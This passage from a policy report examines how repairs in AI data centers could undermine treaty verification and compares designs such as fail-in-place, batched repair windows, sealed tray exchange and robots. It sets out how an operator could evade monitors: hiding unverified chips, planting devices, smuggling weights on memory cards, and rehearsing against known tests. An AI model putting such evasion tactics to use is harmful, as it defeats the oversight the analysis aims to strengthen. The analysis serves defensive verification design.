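The average gap is more informative about large-scale cheating. If openings are random and clearance times are stable, the number of unverified trays will usually stay between about 35 and 65. An operator that wanted to keep 5,000 accelerators unverified at once would need 1,250 trays awaiting clearance, 25 times the usual 50. The verifier would notice a jump that large from the count alone, though one extra tray would be within normal variation.

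Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a way to assess compliance that also works for large quantities. A data center keeps a register of what its chips are doing, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator then tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. An average of 200 unverified accelerators adds up to about 1.75 million chip-hours a year, which the verifier could subtract from the total it can account for. The verifier could not tell from this figure whether one of those accelerators had a listening device attached.

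### Stolen chips and one altered device

The table applies the IAEA's sampling formula to the 9,000 repairs, assuming that a thorough examination always exposes a falsified repair. Each theft is of whole trays, with four accelerators per tray.

| What the operator wants | Falsified repairs | Repairs to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 accelerators | 1,250 | 22 |
| 20 accelerators | 5 | about 4,100 |
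| One altered tray | 1 | 8,550 |

The middle row matters for the draft agreement because 20 stolen H100s would exceed its limit of 16 outside monitored facilities. Five falsified repairs could therefore be enough for a violation, and the verifier would have to check nearly half of all repairs to have a good chance of finding one. Baker and colleagues focus instead on rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier with that aim could accept much weaker checks on individual repairs, as long as accelerators did not disappear in large numbers.

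The optimist can also argue that an altered tray does little harm if it cannot communicate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster's connection to the outside world instead of every accelerator or server. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on these connections would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the data center. Someone could still alter a tray during a repair, but any data it sent out would have to pass through a monitored link.

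Hidden channels, such as radio, sound and signals in power cables and cooling pipes, could bypass the taps. MIRI's survey concludes that fairly inexpensive defenses could limit such channels to a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years. This is a strong reason to doubt that a single planted transmitter would quickly leak a large model.

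A technician could get around both the taps and the bandwidth limit in the SL5 draft by carrying data out by hand. The same model fits on a small memory card, which someone could hide in a tray during one repair and collect during the next. MIRI lists a flash drive smuggled in and out of the facility as a breach of its defenses, and proposes guards, cameras and unannounced inspections to protect against physical access. Network monitoring therefore makes it less urgent to find every altered part, but more important to search everyone and everything that leaves.

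A single altered device could also help an operator hide other violations. In MIRI's example, an undeclared hard drive keeps data through a scheduled memory wipe. The most valuable target may be the verifier's own equipment, since one compromised tap could conceal the activity of hundreds of accelerators. Both Cankaya and MIRI rely on physical security to prevent this. Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of the taps' cables but only random inspections of most other components.

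Deterrence is another reason for optimism. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to avoid detection. The operator should comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, exceeds what it expects to gain. In the earlier example of experts who review a tenth of the recordings, the chance is 5%, so the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain. That may be true if the gain is 20 accelerators worth about $600,000 and exposure would end a major treaty, but it is less certain if the gain is a model that could give a country a military advantage.

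An operator can also improve its odds by practicing. Cankaya acknowledges that attackers could secretly test their methods on a copy of the monitoring system and use only those that work reliably. This would be easy for repairs, because an operator with thousands of identical trays could take one to an unmonitored workshop, hide a device in it and rework it until the alteration no longer showed in photographs. The verifier should keep some of its tests secret and vary them, since the operator can rehearse only against the tests it knows about.

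### What AI verification proposals say about servicing

Research on AI verification has so far focused on what chips compute and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and grouped their policies into 34 categories, none specifically about repair or maintenance. The eight include the draft agreement and the reports by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues. Two of the categories, on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, could cover repairs, but a facility would also need rules for replacing parts and clearing them afterwards.

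Koopmanschap and Barten consider inspectors, cameras, network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and repeated calculations together technically sufficient to prevent violations in monitored facilities. They argue that this would hold even if dangerous AI systems required fewer chips, because the verifier monitors each chip individually. Repairs complicate this argument because a tray on a workbench is temporarily outside much of that monitoring, and a few unverified chips matter more as the number needed for a violation falls.

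Other parts of the proposals would make servicing easier. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips. If they were already on site to verify how the operator uses the chips, some of them could also watch repairs, so the verifier would not need to send anyone specially. The aim is to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside chips that would later allow fewer inspections.

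*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement that began now would therefore depend on people for at least five years. It would probably still need them afterwards, because a chip that reports its own activity does not show what a technician has attached to the board beside it.

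Stronger protection can also make repairs harder. Scher and Thiergart describe adding a secure processor to each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the technology that researchers still need to develop. Technicians would need an authorized way to open these enclosures without ruining working accelerators. An operator that learned to imitate the authorization could open them too, so the verifier would have to control the authorization as carefully as its seals.

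Of these proposals, Cankaya's deals most directly with maintenance. Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of what people touch and warns that attackers may replace or modify hardware during supply, construction or operation. Cankaya also writes that a full design must specify how to secure every stage of the equipment's life, but leaves those details for later work. This seems reasonable for a technical draft, although a government could not safely sign an agreement until the missing procedures were written.

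The verifier's equipment will also need servicing. In 2022 the IAEA had 1,414 cameras in use or ready for use at 238 facilities. A system like Cankaya's would add network taps, sensors and a separate set of computers for checking samples. When a device fails, the verifier's technician has to work inside the operator's building, and the operator will want an escort who can tell whether the replacement contains a listening device. Cankaya suggests making the simple optical components easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

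A fairly inexpensive pilot could reduce the uncertainty about repair times and staffing. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and tests in which a team tries to defeat the verification system. A servicing pilot could run in one commercial data hall for a few months and measure how long technicians wait for observers and how long the verifier takes to clear each tray. Organizers could also instruct some technicians to hide a device or remove a working accelerator without being noticed, which would give the first direct evidence of how often observers at a server rack miss a deliberate violation.

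## Designing facilities to be opened less often

Each opening gives the operator a chance to copy model weights or plant a device, even if observers can keep up with 25 openings a day. Ordinary data centers already use some methods that would reduce the number of openings, mostly to save money.

### Leaving failed parts in place

Fail-in-place operation means leaving a broken part where it is and working around it. The idea predates modern AI hardware. *Modelling Resilience in Cloud-Scale Data Centres* (2011) describes leaving failed components in place and perhaps replacing a whole rack once several of its servers have failed.

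If accelerators fail at random and nobody repairs them, the share lost is:

share lost = 1 − e^(−*aT*)

Here *a* is the number of failures per accelerator per year, and *T* is the time without repairs in years. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 2% of the accelerators are lost after three months without repairs. If one failure idles a whole tray of four, the exponent is four times as large and about 9% are lost. The table also shows the loss for work that needs all 72 accelerators in a rack.

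| Time without repairs | Only the failed accelerator is lost | Each failure idles a tray of 4 | Each failure idles a rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7% | 3% | 42% |
| 3 months | 2% | 9% | 80% |
| 1 year | 9% | 30% | 99.8% |
| 5 years | 36% | 83% | practically 100% |

Large training jobs tie many accelerators together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* calculates that a job that splits its work across groups of 64 GPUs can lose nearly 10% of its computing power when just 0.1% of GPUs are out of action. The paper proposes software that lets a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs. In simulations, this reduced the loss to 3% even with very many failures, or below 1% if the rack could give the damaged group extra electrical power. For running trained models, *FailSafe* (2025) demonstrates a similar system that reorganizes itself after a GPU fails and continues on the others.

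Microsoft has tried fail-in-place on ordinary cloud servers. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that switches off a faulty memory module, drive or fan and returns the server to work without it. In simulations of 66 clusters over six years, this cut repairs by 50–60% without reducing the capacity available to customers. Microsoft also used the system on some of its clusters for a few months. These servers typically have at least 24 memory modules and six drives, so they can easily spare one or two, whereas a compute tray that loses one of its four accelerators loses a quarter of its computing power.

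Chips that keep working after their first faults might eventually let operators open facilities less often. *Oobleck* (2025) models a data center with 10,000 chips over four years. At failure rates that would force operators to replace more than 50 ordinary chips, they would replace less than one of these fault-tolerant chips on average.

If failed parts are left in place, an operator could report working accelerators as dead and use them secretly. After a year without repairs, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 8,600 dead ones. A dead chip cannot produce an attestation, so the verifier cannot tell from a missing attestation whether the chip is really dead. If the whole tray is out of use, the verifier can have the tray's power disconnected and seal the connector. If the tray's other three accelerators are still running, the verifier could measure the tray's power use and test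 the supposedly dead part at the next opening.

### Microsoft's underwater data center

Microsoft's Project Natick went further and sealed an entire small data center for two years. In June 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder containing about 860 servers and filled with dry nitrogen to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. Nobody could repair anything inside until the company retrieved it in July 2020.

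Microsoft reported that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, six of 855 servers failed underwater (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 on land (5.9%). TechRadar gives eight failures underwater, which would still be under 1%. Because so few servers failed, the ratio is imprecise, and based on the Tom's Hardware figures, the failure rate on land could plausibly have been 3 to 24 times the rate underwater.

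The cause is also uncertain. The Microsoft team suspected that the main reasons were nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into equipment. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects. If people were an important cause of failures, avoiding one repair would sometimes prevent another.

Natick is weak evidence about AI hardware because it contained no GPUs. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) give its total power as 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server. A single H100 accelerator draws about 700 watts. They also point out that a less corrosive atmosphere does not prevent failures in optical links. They think the main obstacle to training a large model underwater is that these links need hands-on maintenance, though a government could overcome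 this by paying for many spare links and servers.

Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Teague and colleagues report that many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. The Chinese company Highlander has operated commercial underwater modules off Hainan since 2023 but has not disclosed which processors they contain.

A verifier would probably prefer a similar container on land, where inspectors could examine the outside at any time. The nitrogen might also help, because anyone who went inside would need breathing equipment or would have to let air in first, which the verifier's own oxygen sensor would record.

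### Spare capacity

A facility can wait longer for repairs if it already has working spares installed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 9,216 accelerators in blocks of 64. Four jobs of 2,048 accelerators each leave 16 blocks spare, or 11% of the system. Optical switches can replace a faulty block with a spare one without anybody moving a cable.

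Without repairs, the 16 spare blocks would be gone in about a week if accelerators failed at 9% a year and each failure took a whole block out of use. Operators could make the reserve last longer by continuing to use damaged blocks for smaller jobs.

Other systems keep similar reserves. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a language model project that used 60 servers, kept four spares, and had hardware problems almost every week. In a study of the Illinois supercomputer, Cui and colleagues projected that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. Making each server available 99.9% of the time would cut that to a quarter.

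For a verifier, installed spares are working accelerators with no declared job. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* calculates a spare rate of 7.6% for one configuration. At that rate, a site using 100,000 accelerators would have 7,600 spares, far more than the 200 that would be awaiting clearance under tray seals. The safest arrangement is to keep the spares switched off under the verifier's control and activate them one at a time as other accelerators fail.

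Some new racks are designed to keep running during repairs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks can operate while technicians remove switch trays, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. This makes repairs less disruptive but does not reduce how often they are needed. It could also make repairs harder to observe, because technicians would work within reach of trays that are processing live data.

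### Batching repairs

An operator can also save up repairs and do them all during a scheduled window, with the verifier's observers present. Microsoft says in *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* that it is exploring visits to each row of racks every few weeks instead of daily trips to individual servers.

If broken equipment waits twice as long for repair, the facility loses roughly twice as much computing. This follows from a formula in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on data centers in space, that works equally well on the ground. For each kind of failure, the formula multiplies the failure rate by the computing power affected and the time until service resumes, then adds up the results.

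The table applies this to a site with 100,000 accelerators in 25,000 trays, where 9% of accelerators fail each year. It assumes that each failure idles its tray until the next window and that technicians then repair everything.

| Time between windows | Average wait | Average share of site idle | Trays opened per window | Trays opened per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 0.3% | 170 | 8,900 |
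| 1 month | 15 days | 1.5% | 740 | 8,900 |
| 3 months | 6.5 weeks | 4.4% | 2,150 | 8,600 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 16% | 7,600 | 7,600 |

Batching repairs hardly changes how many trays technicians open, since every broken tray still needs one. It reduces the number of occasions when people enter the hall, from dozens a day to as few as one a year. That matters most when the seal is on something larger than a tray. With quarterly windows, technicians would open racks about 4,500 times a year instead of 9,000, because many racks would have several faults by then. If each window lasted a week, a seal on the hall door could stay intact for 12 weeks out of 13, whereas with continuous servicing it would be broken almost all the time.

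The observers' total workload would be about the same. At two hours per tray, a quarterly window would need about 540 eight-hour shifts, or 77 observers working all seven days of a week. A traveling team could visit a different site each week, which may be easier to organize than keeping permanent staff at every site.

Scheduled windows also make unauthorized work easier to spot, because anyone at an open rack outside a window would be suspicious, even with a work order. The operator would still need an exception for urgent faults such as coolant leaks, and the verifier should limit how often the operator can use it without an inspection of the whole hall.

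The windows would be harder to watch. With hundreds of trays open at once, technicians could move parts between them, and an operator would know weeks in advance when to have a false fault ready. The observers could counter this by letting each team open only one tray at a time and deciding the order of repairs on the day.

Long intervals between repairs would probably lose too much capacity without fail-in-place software, which keeps a server in use after a part fails. Lyu and colleagues simulated repairing cloud servers every 3, 6 and 12 months, and judged the losses from long intervals prohibitive if each fault took a whole server out of use. Their fail-in-place software reduced the lost capacity by 38% with quarterly repairs and 55% with annual ones.

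### Exchanging whole sealed trays

A technician in the hall can remove a faulty tray with its seal intact and insert a sealed spare that the verifier has already cleared. Specialists then open and repair the faulty tray under inspection in a separate workshop. Staff in the hall only need to know how to exchange trays and compare seal numbers.

Recent hardware suits this approach. StorageReview reports that Vera Rubin compute trays connect automatically when a technician slides them into the rack, apart from two coolant hoses. To remove a tray, the technician also has to disconnect network cables from the ports that Tom's Hardware saw on the front. The manufacturer says that a compute tray for the earlier GB300 rack took about 100 minutes to assemble and that the new design is 18 times faster to assemble and service, which would reduce assembly to about six minutes.

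Workshop staff would open as many trays as technicians now open in the hall, but they would be much easier to watch. The workshop can have fixed cameras over every bench, X-ray equipment, and guards who search everyone at a single door. Nobody there works beside running servers or under pressure to restart a training job. Inspectors are too scarce to attend every hall, but they could work in one place.

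Trays in transit or under repair need replacements. At 25 exchanges a day and two weeks per repair, the site would need about 350 spare trays, or 1.4% of its total. At the draft agreement's price for H100s, the accelerators in these spares would cost about $44 million.

Transporting the tray creates a new weakness, because someone could steal it, tamper with it on the way, or deliver an identical-looking one in its place. The verifier could put a hard-to-copy label on the tray and a time-recording seal on its crate, both of which Mangan and colleagues proposed for fuel casks. It would also compare the departure and arrival times with the expected length of the trip. A tray goes into quarantine if it arrives late or if the seal recorded an unexplained opening. The same checks apply on the way back.

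Shipments should be small, because a crate of five trays contains 20 accelerators, more than the 16 the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities. An on-site workshop connected to the hall by a monitored corridor would avoid most of the transport risk, but it would serve only one site.

The operator must also erase its secrets before the tray leaves, which is easiest if the drives are encrypted with a key that the operator keeps elsewhere and can destroy.

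Finally, a corrupt team in a workshop can tamper with more trays than individual technicians could. About 30% of the site's trays would pass through the workshop in the first year, so a team with a reliable method could alter thousands. The verifier would need to rotate the workshop's staff and send some repaired trays to an independent laboratory.

### Moving parts outside the seal

Power supplies, pumps and optical modules need regular attention but do not perform the AI computation. If designers put them where technicians can reach them without breaking a seal, many visits will no longer count as openings. In the middle repair estimate, about 75 of every 170 visits do not involve opening a server, so up to 44% of visits could leave every seal intact.

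The technician would still have some influence over the sealed equipment. Stopping a pump could overheat a rack, which would create a genuine reason to open it. Power cables can carry hidden signals, so a modified power supply might receive data from inside. Network ports are the most serious risk, because an altered optical module could copy traffic and a technician could connect an undeclared device to an open port.

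A safer layout would cover the ports and run short, fixed cables from the sealed tray to a panel outside it, where the optical modules would plug in. The verifier could put its monitoring equipment on the sealed side of the panel, so all traffic would pass through that equipment before reaching anything a technician could change. Copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 meters, according to Teague and colleagues, so the panel would have to be close to the tray.

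Hardware design may be moving in the opposite direction. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) discusses co-packaged optics, in which optical components sit beside the chip instead of in a plug-in module. Spare lasers can take over when others fail, which should make replacements less frequent. But if the whole optical unit fails, someone has to reach it inside the tray.

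### Robots

By 2026 operators were using robots for simple data center work and testing them on repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED, says Meta already has robots moving heavy racks and tracking inventory at several sites. At its campus in Altoona, Iowa, Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables since June 2025. It is also testing a robotic arm that switches servers off and on and, at an Ohio site, machines that reseat components.

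The cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, and its inventory robots cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." Microsoft has used one robot arm in a laboratory to push cables aside while another inserted an optical module.

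Exchanging a tray that connects automatically should be easier for a robot than rerouting cables. A robot could stay permanently inside a sealed hall and receive spare trays through a hatch. People would then have no routine reason to enter, and the verifier could concentrate on what passed through the hatch. A robot also has no clothing in which to hide items, and it can record its every movement exactly.

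But the operator could program its own robot to plug in a hidden device, so the verifier would have to check the robot as carefully as it checks the servers. Both sides could approve and sign each version of the robot's software, and the robot's controller could attest before every job that it is running an approved version. The verifier should also watch through its own cameras, because altered software could falsify the robot's record. If people can steer the robot remotely, somebody has to check their commands too, which could recreate the problem with Microsoft's digital escorts.

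Approving the robot's software could be slow, particularly if it relies on a trained AI model whose behavior reviewers cannot predict by reading code. A simple machine that can only slide trays in and out would be much easier to approve than a general-purpose two-armed robot. Robots also break down, and unless the robot can travel to the hatch for repair, a person will sometimes have to enter the hall to fix it.

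### Comparing the options

The table uses the same site with 100,000 accelerators and a 9% failure rate. The figures come from the calculations above, not from trials in monitored facilities.

| Option | Openings avoided | Capacity lost | Remaining assurance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave failed parts in place for a year | All until the year ends | 9% by then, or 30% if each failure idles a tray | Working accelerators reported as dead |
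| Repair in weekly windows | Almost no tray openings, but people enter only 52 times a year | 0.3% on average | Parts moved between open trays |
| Repair in quarterly windows | About 4% of tray openings and half of rack openings | 4.4% on average | The same, with more trays open |
| Exchange sealed trays | Nearly all in the hall, but the workshop opens as many | 1.4% of trays held as spares | Transport, and tampering in the workshop |
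| Put serviceable parts outside the seal | Up to 44% of visits no longer break a seal | Very little | Network ports, power and cooling |
| Use robots | None directly, but fewer people enter | Unknown, as robots are still slow | The robot's software and its own repairs |

Combining these options by exchanging sealed trays during weekly windows would keep almost all repair work out of the hall and leave less than 2% of the site idle, counting the spares.

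### The operators' objection

Operators have good reason to resist long waits. Wen and colleagues describe uptime as a primary driver of cloud revenue and say faster repairs reduce spending on spare capacity. The pressure to repair quickly is even greater at a new site, where customers are waiting for all the promised machines and the last difficult repairs can delay delivery.

The figures support the operators. Closing a hall for months just to avoid paying people to watch repairs would be wasteful. At the draft agreement's price for H100s, quarterly windows would leave about $136 million worth of accelerators idle on average. Spread over a five-year life, that is $27 million a year, or about ten times the pay of 20 full-time observers. Weekly windows would idle about $11 million worth of accelerators, or roughly $2 million a year.

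The objection is weaker for short waits, because repairs are often slow already. Lyu and colleagues report that half of server repairs at Microsoft's cloud business took more than three days, and that about 2% of servers were awaiting repair at any time. Fewer repairs would also save operators some money. The researchers estimate that repairs account for 9–12% of the total cost of Microsoft's cloud servers, and that fail-in-place software could cut the total cost by 4.5–6%.

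An agreement that caps computing power could exempt spares that the verifier keeps switched off, which would make the remaining cost easier to accept. Operators could then install enough spares to last until the next opening without giving up permitted capacity. Going months without an opening would still make sense for a small cluster with exceptionally sensitive model weights, where one theft could cost far more than the idle accelerators.
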